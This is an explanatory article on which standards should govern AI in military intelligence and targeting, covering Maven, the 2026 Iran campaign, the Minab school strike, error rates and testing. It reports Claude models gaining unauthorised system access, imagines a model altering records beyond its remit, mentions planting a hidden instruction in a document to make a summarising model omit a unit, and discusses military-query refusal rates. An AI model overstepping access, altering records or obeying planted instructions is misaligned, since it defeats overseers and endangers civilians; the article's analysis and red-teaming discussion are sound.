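# Which standards should decide whether AI may be used in military intelligence and targeting

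## Where AI enters intelligence work and targeting

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, attack it and judge the result. It relies on intelligence, the work of collecting information about an adversary and making sense of it. For most of their history, both were slow because people did the looking, listening and cross-checking themselves. Over the past decade, the United States, Israel and other states have given part of this work to artificial intelligence software that picks out vehicles in satellite images, translates intercepted speech, merges reports from many sensors and draws up lists of targets. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which analyse information and make recommendations while a person decides. The best-known example is the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war against Iran. Armed forces, suppliers,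 courts and legislators disagree about what standards such software should have to meet.

### One target, from raw data to damage assessment

Take an imagined case: a long shed at the edge of a port town, which no military map yet marks. A commander preparing for a possible war asks for options against the enemy's missile force. With that request the US process begins, in the six-step account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* that appears in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.)

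The next step is collection, in which satellites photograph the coast, drones film the roads and listening posts record radio traffic. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also lists social media and commercial data brokers among the sources that feed the American system. Intelligence officers choose what to look for, but they get back far more material than any staff could go through.

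Processing is meant to make that volume manageable, and AI does much of it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools: computer-vision models that detect and track objects, language software that parses text and speech, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that draft briefings. According to the company Primer's marketing, one of its speech products filters music out of intercepted audio, translates the speech and reduces it to bullet points. Suppose an image model flags heavy trucks entering the shed at night, and a speech system picks out a phone call about a "delivery". Nobody has made any decision about an attack at this point, but the software has already selected which few minutes of film and which call an analyst will examine.

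The analyst now has to work out what the shed is used for. The software may suggest a label, such as "missile storage", which the analyst accepts, rejects or holds back until better pictures arrive. Wood and colleagues point out that a system poorly trained in a dialect can flag a harmless local phrase as suspicious. In this example, the delivery may be fish rather than missiles.

If the label stands, the shed can become a target nomination, a proposal to consider a person, object or place for attack. In Joshi's account, an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Software can propose entries by cross-checking open and classified sources, and can rank them. Intelligence staff are responsible for the database's contents. A specialist called a weaponeer then pairs the shed with a suitable munition,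 and software suggests matches for this too.

A lawyer next advises the commander on the consequences of a strike. The advice turns on the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, and above all on three of them:

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
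- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call off an attack that turns out to break the other two rules.

For the shed, this means establishing whether it really holds missiles, who lives next door, and whether a smaller bomb or a later strike would spare them. According to the Brennan Center, the US military reportedly uses AI even to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. Software made to protect civilians seems scarcer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them.

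Defense One reports that US policy requires humans to select every target. A planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, and an operations staff turns the plan into orders for particular units. Software can shorten these stages and partly arrange the options the commander chooses from.

A crew then carries out the attack, and damage assessment completes the cycle. Software helps compare the site before and after, and analysts judge whether the shed is gone and what else was destroyed with it. Lewis stresses the importance of this assessment. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. A force that does not study the effects of its AI-supported operations cannot tell whether the tools make them better or worse.

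### Three kinds of use

The shed case involved two kinds of software, one for processing intelligence and one for recommending targets. Wood and colleagues distinguish these from each other and from autonomous weapons.

Intelligence processing describes what is there or what someone said, while target recommendation proposes an attack. Lavender, an Israel Defense Forces system known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, scores individuals by their phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and how often they change address. It then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. A companion system, Gospel, covers buildings, tunnels, bridges and other structures. Israel says that a human operator must always approve a strike, and has played down the software as a glorified Excel sheet.

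An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons, including the Israeli Harpy, which seeks out radars, have existed for decades. A more recent product from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones lets a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator.

Wood and colleagues note that software for processing and software for recommendation can make exactly the same mistake, and that the difference lies in how much weight the output carries. In processing, people hand over reading and sorting, while in recommendation they may also hand over part of the choice of whom to kill. The boundary is blurry, though. Palantir says its MetaConstellation platform, which merges sensor data, can notify users whenever conditions they have defined are met. An alert about trucks at a shed is intelligence in peacetime, but during an air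 campaign the same alert from the same software comes close to nominating a target.

Governments wrote much of their policy on military AI with autonomous weapons in mind. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The Pentagon's directive, as the Brennan Center summarises it, requires senior officials to review whether an autonomous weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" before they approve its use. A system that suggests targets to an analyst does not fire a weapon, so on this description it needs no such review, even if the analyst spends only seconds on the approval. In its dispute with the Department of Defense, Anthropic sought to keep its language model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Neither limit would have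 stopped Claude from helping to rank targets for a person to approve.

The law of armed conflict still governs a strike, regardless of what software proposed it. Weapons that act alone receive special scrutiny, but Wood and colleagues give reason to question concentrating it on them. They expect weapons with narrowly limited autonomy to raise mostly problems of reliability and predictability. Decision-support systems raise those problems too, and can also sway the judgement of the person who is supposed to be in charge.

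### Project Maven

Project Maven, the American programme that combined processing with recommendation, began as image recognition. The Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since late 2025) launched it in April 2017 for analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame, often for objects that appeared only for a moment. Google was the original AI contractor. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) says that more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the work in 2018, and that the company then declined to renew the contract.

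Palantir took over, and the programme grew well beyond video. In September 2024 the company announced an Army research contract worth up to nearly $100 million over five years to improve what had become the Maven Smart System. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Newsmax that the system is "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and information about force deployments. According to Defense One, some of its components handle command or damage assessment, and others are specialised AI models that, for instance, detect objects in satellite images. Together they generate targets, match munitions to them and assess the damage.

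The language model, Claude, came last. It let users put questions to Maven in ordinary language, which opened the system to people without specialist training. Sources disagree about how much more it did. Defense One regards Claude as an add-on because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and because Claude, according to Joshi, helps to coordinate the other modules but does not itself recommend targets. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a *Washington Post* report reprinted by The News International, describes a larger role. People familiar with the system told the *Post* that planners across most parts of the military used Claude with Maven daily, and the report suggested that the Pentagon would find it hard to give up. Both accounts can be true, since thousands of users may depend on an interface that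 engineers could replace.

Replacement has begun. The government ended its contracts with Anthropic in late February 2026, though it acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. By June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had stated under oath that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, was in use within Maven. The platform has meanwhile become more entrenched. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a March memo from the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with an established place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the same conference as Stanley that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000.

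### What the figures from the Iran war establish

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. In his prepared remarks (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*), he credited months and sometimes years of careful planning against these targets, and did not credit AI. Defense One (2026) found the same first-day count in fact sheets and statements from US military units.

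The link to Maven came from three people familiar with the system, who told the *Post* anonymously that it was helping with real-time targeting and with setting priorities. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Maven had suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates. War on the Rocks went further, writing that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. Neither Caine's remarks nor the *Post*'s sources support that. If planners had worked on the target set for years, much of the first day's list existed before the war began, and the software's contribution may have been to update, rank and schedule it.

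Officials became more open about AI as the campaign went on. On 11 March, when the US count stood at 5,500 targets, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April and again does not mention AI. In September, Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

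He had already made a more specific claim in court. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes his sworn statement that Maven's "frontier workflows" enabled US forces to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The oath gives the figure some weight, but the government had a reason to stress the military value of xAI's product, because it offered the statement to defend gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. The Straits Times' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes his praise for the efficiency that Grok had made possible. The published extracts do not establish which four days he meant or how the work was divided between Claude and Grok.

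Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged in real time and that forces had "immediately addressed" them through rapid command-and-control systems, LatestLY reports. This is perhaps the most telling number, because years of planning cannot explain those targets and fast processing would have mattered most for them. Caine did not say how many of them Maven had found or nominated. War on the Rocks cites a claim by Project Maven to have accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. The campaign averaged far fewer strikes, about 340 a day (13,000 in 38 days). Software can propose targets much faster than aircraft can hit them, so its capacity to nominate many targets is weak evidence of how much it added to the campaign.

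These counts also don't show how many targets matched their database entries. On the first day a US missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children; in March, Defense One put the toll at 175. According to Defense One's account of the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to the military base next door, a fence had separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. If so, the original error was in an old record and preceded any recommendation. Media reports have also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings, and Maven's role remains unconfirmed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on the system's performance in the war.

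### The standards in dispute

A defence ministry that is considering a system of this kind has to decide what to demand of it. Which standards should a system meet before a government buys it, fields it and relies on it? The candidates are:

- performance criteria, meaning capability, safety and reliability taken together, as shown by testing for a stated use
- human judgement over the decision to attack
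- legal and moral limits on what the system may do
- political neutrality in a model's answers
- speed of delivery to the forces
- assured supply
- availability for "any lawful use"

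## What capability, reliability and safety mean for a targeting system

A ministry that wants to buy systems based on their performance has to specify what it would measure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, defines reliability, robustness, controllability and steerability. It does not define capability or safety, although it commits to giving agencies the most advanced models and lists the protection of troops and civilians among the benefits of AI.

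### The terms, applied to one detector

An image-recognition program might search drone and satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers so that analysts can nominate them as targets. Its capability is what it can do at its best, such as finding a launcher under camouflage netting that every analyst had missed. If it overlooks the same launcher in a nearly identical picture the next morning, it has the capability but lacks reliability, which the memorandum defines as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Another program may find launchers every time they are parked in the open, which makes it reliable but of little use against an enemy who hides them. Because the definition doesn't specify the requirement or the conditions, calling a program reliable conveys very little until the buyer specifies both.

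Robustness is the ability to maintain "a level of performance" when circumstances vary, even beyond those the designers had in mind. A detector that always meets a requirement covering clear days in the desert is reliable, but it is not robust if it fails in snow or when the enemy sets out inflatable decoys. A detector can also be robust but unreliable, because the definition does not specify the level of performance. One that finds 60% of launchers in sun, snow and smoke alike is robust, but it is unreliable if the requirement was 90%.

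Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. A robust detector is hard to control if it keeps no record of which picture led to which nomination. When staff discover that it has been labelling fuel tankers as launchers, they can't find or withdraw the affected entries in the target database. A detector that fails in snow is not robust, but it is controllable if its operators notice within the hour, withdraw its nominations and go back to searching by eye. Since the definition includes outcomes, a force that never checks what its strikes hit does not fully control its targeting software, even if it can switch the software off.

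Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is easy to confuse with controllability. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, says a system should be steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when it drifts. Engineers might retrain the detector to ignore buses and still have no way of noticing, once it is in the field, that it has begun to ignore launchers built on a bus chassis. Steerability also doesn't guarantee a good objective, since a model that engineers have tuned to produce as many nominations per hour as possible is still steerable.

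The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, a definition taken from an American military standard. A targeting system cannot meet this definition because it is meant to help create such conditions. For a targeting system, safety has to mean freedom from unacceptable harm to civilians or one's own forces, and from unacceptable harm caused by the system's unintended actions. Somebody has to decide which harm is unacceptable. Safety also differs from reliability. A detector that crashes every few hours and leaves a blank screen is unreliable, but it may hurt nobody if analysts then take over the search.

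The strike on the school in Minab may be a case of reliable software in an unsafe process. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and the report noted no evidence of a fault in the software. If these accounts are right, Maven may well have performed as required, because it was not required to catch stale records, and those staff were relying on a function it did not have. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, after the attack came to light Palantir built tools for re-checking the intelligence behind a target.

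### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a bus as a launcher, and a false negative when it misses a real launcher. Its detection rate is the share of launchers that it finds, and its false-positive rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. An analyst looking at a flagged vehicle needs a different number, the chance that it really is a launcher. This is the detector's precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers.

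Suppose the detector finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Analysts first run it over a province with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, and then over a military depot with 200 vehicles, also including 100 launchers.

| | Province | Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10,000 | 200 |
| Launchers among them | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers found | 90 | 90 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 10 |
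| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 495 | 5 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 95% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | about 95% | 92.5% |

The software flags 585 vehicles in the province, and more than five in six of those flags are wrong, while nearly all its flags at the depot are right. Its error rates are the same in both places. The results differ because the base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers, is 1% in the province and 50% at the depot. Overall accuracy, which a supplier might well advertise, is higher in the province even though most of the flags there are wrong, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate there.

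The general rule is Bayes' theorem. In the notation of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on the limits of mass screening, π is the base rate, s the detection rate and q the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

According to the paper, precision falls sharply once the expected false alarms far outnumber the expected true detections. In the province, the expected figures are 495 false alarms and 90 true detections. To reach 95% precision there without losing detections, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, from 5% to about 0.05%. They could make the detector stricter, so that it flags only the vehicles it scores highest. That removes false alarms, but according to the paper, beyond a certain point it also loses true targets, which offsets part of the gain.

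A successful campaign makes this worse. Suppose aircraft destroy 90 of the 100 launchers in the province and nothing else changes. The detector will then find nine of the remaining ten and still flag 495 other vehicles, so its precision drops below 2%. Staff who learned to trust the detector in the first week would be wrong to still trust it by the fourth, even though its code is the same.

Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each flag. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the flags are right, so that about 90% of the vehicles scored at 90% turn out to be launchers. A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If 1% of the vehicles in the province are launchers, a program that scored every vehicle at 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the launchers. Scores calibrated in one place may also be wrong in another. If engineers adjust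 the scores at the depot, a score of 95% may be accurate there, while a vehicle with the same score in the province is probably a lorry.

Rules of engagement demand positive identification before an attack. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that term as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. No percentage defines reasonable certainty, but an analyst who takes a badly calibrated confidence score of 95% at face value may feel more certain than the evidence justifies. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) therefore describes a reliable system as one that has high detection rates and adequate false-alarm rates, and that also tells its user when a result is ambiguous or its confidence is low.

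Published error figures for real systems rarely allow such an analysis. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting* cites reporting that Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks individuals, produced about 37,000 recommendations with an estimated error rate of around 10%, and infers that several thousand people may have been misclassified. The inference holds if 10% is the share of recommendations that were wrong, which would make about 3,700 people. But it could also be the share of uninvolved people whom the system wrongly flagged, or the share of all its judgements that were mistaken, and an officer could not use either of those figures alone to decide how far to trust a name on the list. An older comparison of Maven with human analysts also leaves out how often either saw a target where there was none. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data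 to identify targets*, the system correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%.

What the testers counted as an error also matters. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and finds a risk of false positives at every stage. A force may wrongly judge that a given role makes its holder a lawful target, that a particular man holds that role, or that he is the man now entering the house. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) expects errors to accumulate in this way through every phase of an attack, including the later assessment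 that should reveal them. How fast they accumulate depends on whether people catch mistakes along the way, and the errors are unlikely to be independent when one faulty record feeds several stages.

No single accuracy figure can show that a targeting system is fit for use. A buyer needs at least the detection rate, the false-positive rate, an estimate of the base rate where the force will use the system, and a statement of what the testers counted as a mistake.

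### What officials and suppliers mean by "reliable"

So far reliability has meant correct output. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, people used the word for other things too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant correct output when he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also offered joint research to improve them.

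Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that AI software might fail in the next operation after the Venezuela raid. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". Software going down is a failure of availability, while a refusal is a failure of compliance, since the model is running but does not produce the requested answer. Michael also said, in a podcast that SecurityWeek reported on, that he needed "a reliable, steady partner", but he was describing a supplier's willingness to work on autonomous weapons, which no test of a model can measure.

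The White House memorandum lists availability and reliability separately among the things that testing and security measures should assure. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), distinguishes the two less clearly. It promises troops AI that "they can rely on" when it matters most, and also promises to stop any company from disabling their systems. The memorandum does not list compliance separately. Under its definition, a refusal counts as unreliability only if the buyer had required an answer to that kind of question.

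A remedy for one of these problems may undo the remedy for another. Michael's remedy for lost access is to have several suppliers on the same terms. That protects availability, but each new model has its own pattern of errors. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* relays a warning that, if Claude were removed, operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and validate again that the replacements worked as expected. People who spoke to Defense One thought that replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer. Even with an assured supply, operators can't count on a replacement's answers until someone has validated it.

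Evidence on how often models refuse military questions appears contradictory. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%, and there were few outright refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions written by US Army veterans and found refusal rates of up to 98.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which was tested in both studies, answered 94.3% of the questions correctly in the first and refused 94.7% in the second.

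Most of this difference comes from the choice of questions. Johns and colleagues asked models to recognise a rule among three options, and removed violent content from the questions by hand. FitzGerald and colleagues told the veterans to write realistic, common queries that a model might consider unsafe. Neither figure estimates how often a model would refuse an intelligence officer in an ordinary week. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose ones refuse too much. Still, the high rates are hard to dismiss for the kind of query they cover, and Johns and colleagues found that refusals, even when rare, tended to involve high-consequence matters, such as when rules permit an engagement.

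A model can answer a question without answering it correctly. When FitzGerald and colleagues altered one military model to suppress refusals, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. That loss is small, but they measured it on only one model. One of their auxiliary test sets, which another model had generated, contained questions that could not be answered. One was about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment but did not name a carrier. Declining such a question for lack of information is correct, and the researchers sensibly counted those replies separately from policy refusals.

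A model can be more reliable than another in one sense and less reliable in a different one. Suppose analysts ask two models whether each of 1,000 buildings is in military use. Model A declines to answer for 50 buildings and gets 19 of the remaining 950 wrong. Model B answers for all 1,000 and gets 80 wrong. A is more reliable if the measure is correct output, since 2% of its answers are wrong against 8% of B's, but B is more reliable if the measure is compliance. A also gives slightly more correct answers, 931 against 920. The bigger difference for an intelligence staff is that analysts can see A's refusals and look into those 50 buildings by other means, while they can't tell B's 80 errors from its correct answers. A is the better choice when there is time to check.

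B can be the better choice when there is no time for a person to take over after a refusal. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael raised such a case with Amodei in December 2025. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. If most of A's 50 refusals are on questions like this, A fails almost completely at this task despite its good average. B would then be preferable, unless its errors include mistaking an airliner for a missile, in which case no answer would have been better than a wrong one. These figures also don't measure availability. If B runs on a supplier's servers and A on the military's own, a cut cable or a cancelled contract would make B unavailable.

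### Safety for whom

Amodei cited safety as well as reliability, saying that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that puts "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Warfighters and civilians do not always face the same risk, and the civilians most exposed to targeting are usually those on the other side of the conflict.

In the province with 10,000 vehicles, the 100 launchers could be firing at the force's own bases. On a loose setting, the detector finds 98 of them but wrongly flags 15% of the other vehicles, or 1,485. On a strict setting, it wrongly flags only 0.2%, or about 20, but it finds 70 launchers and leaves 30 free to fire. A commander who thinks first of the troops in those bases will want the loose setting, while the people driving the other 9,900 vehicles would much prefer the strict one. Analysts should reject the false flags before anyone attacks, but 1,485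 is a lot to reject under fire. A better detector would reduce this conflict but not end it, because any detector that makes mistakes still needs a threshold that trades missed launchers against false flags.

A system can also cause harm through actions that nobody intended, even if it identifies every target correctly. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. In a military network, a model assigned to update a target list might alter records outside its remit while the list still looks orderly. Requiring a person to confirm every change reduces this danger, but it also delays warnings to the bases under fire, which can leave troops less protected.

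AI companies and researchers also often use "safety" to mean training a model to decline dangerous requests. FitzGerald and colleagues use the word this way when they call safety behaviours a hindrance to soldiers, whereas Johns and colleagues describe their test of military law as a safety benchmark. Neither study measured harm to people. Knowing the rule on proportionality is a useful capability, but a model can state the rule correctly and still identify the wrong building as a target.

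These distinctions matter because a more accurate system can still produce more wrong targets if staff use it to make more nominations. If precision rises from 90% to 95% and staff triple their output from 100 nominations to 300, the wrong ones increase from 10 to 15. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, argues that high-quality, high-performing AI is the safest AI. That is largely true when the number of nominations is fixed, because fewer errors then mean fewer wrong targets, but the number rarely stays fixed. Performance, in the ordinary sense of correct identifications, also doesn't account for the troops whom a cautious setting exposes to danger or the records that a model alters without permission.

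### A threshold for each use

The same article makes a better proposal, to accredit models for specific uses instead of giving them one general approval. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that the NGA had already begun a pilot programme for accrediting computer-vision models. The agency's own distinction between warning and targeting missions, described in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, shows why the use matters. In a warning mission, analysts look for anything that departs from the normal pattern, while in a targeting mission they have to tell combatants from non-combatants. An unusual number of lorries at a port justifies a warning, even if the cause turns out to be a fish festival, but it does not justify an attack on the port.

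Suppose that software sorts 100,000 intercepted messages, of which 200 matter. It passes 5,000 to the analysts, including 190 of those that matter. Its precision is under 4%, but the analysts should welcome it, because they read a twentieth of the messages and miss only ten that matter. A false positive takes them a minute to dismiss. If software nominated buildings for attack at the same precision, about 24 of every 25 nominations would be wrong.

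In decision theory, flagging an item is worthwhile when the probability that it is a real find exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false positive and M is the harm from a miss. If a lost message is 99 times as bad as a wasted minute, the software should pass on anything with a probability above 1%. If attacking the wrong building is 99 times as bad as missing the right one, it should nominate nothing below 99%. The formula shows why the thresholds differ, but a commander is not free to choose the values of F and M. The law requires everything feasible to be done to verify a target, however valuable it is, so a high M does not remove that duty.

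Sorting errors are tolerable only up to a point, because a miss at the sorting stage can lead to a false positive at the nomination stage. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an analyst who reportedly noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019. The observation went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. The fault lay in the link between databases, but a sorting program that discarded the analyst's note would have had the same effect, and the ordinary measure would have counted this as one missed document among thousands. Buyers who set the threshold for such a program therefore have to consider how later stages will use its output, and set a stricter limit on missing evidence that a place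 is civilian than on missing another report about lorries.

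## How reliability is tested and what a test can show

A threshold for each use helps a buyer only if somebody can test whether a system meets it. For a targeting system, test and evaluation should end in a decision to qualify the software for a stated use or to reject it. Testing the model is only one step in the full procedure, which begins with a written statement of the use and includes a plan for taking the software out of service.

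### Use, threshold and test data

Before testing the program that looks for mobile missile launchers, testers would write down its use and the conditions. For example, it might nominate launchers in one coastal province to analysts, by day and night, using data from two types of drone, with at least ten minutes for an analyst to check each nomination. The test result will hold only for this use under these conditions. A force that later runs the program on satellite pictures of mountains, or cuts the ten minutes to one, is using an untested system. For a similar reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon build benchmarks, meaning shared tasks and measures for comparing systems, around particular missions and regional commands.

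Testers should next fix the metric and the threshold, before they see any results. Otherwise a supplier can pick whichever figure makes its product look best. For example, the requirement might be to find at least 90% of launchers and flag no more than 0.05% of other vehicles. That false-positive rate would give about 95% precision in the province.

Testers then need labelled data, which here means pictures in which someone has established what each vehicle is. Labels are expensive. Federal News Network (2024) reported that the NGA planned a $700 million competition for labelling work. Launchers are also rare, so a usable test set will contain a far higher share of them than the province does. Testers therefore have to calculate the precision for the province instead of taking it directly from the test results.

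The labels used to score a test contain mistakes. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of how often language models make things up, used reference answers written by a model, and 97.2% of a checked sample were correct. A perfect system scored against labels like these would seem to be wrong 2.8% of the time, so the test could not show an error rate below 1%.

The test material also has to be new to the system. Bang and colleagues found that an older question set, TruthfulQA, had lost much of its value partly because it had entered models' training data. Their test generates 5,000 new short questions for each evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a government platform that similarly grades models on exclusive data.

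### How many clean trials are enough

Now the testers run the program and count its errors. Suppose it makes none in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, which gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

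upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate the test supports | Errors this still allows in 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 10% | 100 |
| 300 | under 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | 1 |

At 1,000 nominations a day, a bound of 1% still allows ten errors a day, or 380 over a campaign as long as the 38-day one in Iran. War on the Rocks cites a public goal of using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, and at that pace the same rate would mean ten errors an hour. The program's error rate may be far below 1%, since a perfect system would also produce a clean run, but a test with 300 trials cannot show whether it is.

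However, a test that allows no errors will often fail good software. A program with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. With 3,000 trials, testers can allow up to 20 errors and still put the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, and the same program would pass about nine times in ten. The larger test requires ten times as much labelled data.

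The two requirements for the launcher detector need very different amounts of evidence. Finding all 30 launchers in a test would support a detection rate of 90%. The limit on false flags is much stricter, so supporting it would take a test on about 6,000 other vehicles with no false flags.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight over the same parked lorry amount to little more than one trial. If the frames come from 30 sites, and the program gets either every frame from a site right or every frame wrong, then n is 30 and the bound is about 10%.

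### Deception, operators and the field

In red-teaming, testers play the enemy and try to fool the program. They park inflatable launchers beside real ones, hang up netting and paint misleading shapes on the roofs of lorries. To attack a language model that summarises captured documents, they might hide an instruction in one of the documents telling it to leave out a certain unit. Testers also degrade the inputs by blurring frames, switching off sensors and interrupting the network. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a unit inside the Pentagon do the red-teaming, because suppliers are unlikely to match the department's knowledge of classified threats.

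The analysts who will use the software take part in the next trial. Suppose that analysts working alone misjudge 120 of 1,000 buildings, the software alone misjudges 80, and the analysts with the software misjudge 100. A buyer who compared only the analysts' results with and without the software would see an improvement, but would miss that the analysts overrule the software's correct answers more often than they catch its wrong ones.

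The Federation of American Scientists describes something similar in Air Combat Evolution, a Pentagon research programme in which test pilots could override the software. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Operators can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of accepting a recommendation that other evidence should make them doubt.

A system that passes can go to one headquarters before the others. For the first few weeks it might run in the background, making target nominations that nobody acts on while staff compare them with the analysts' own. This tests the software on real pictures and traffic without influencing any attack.

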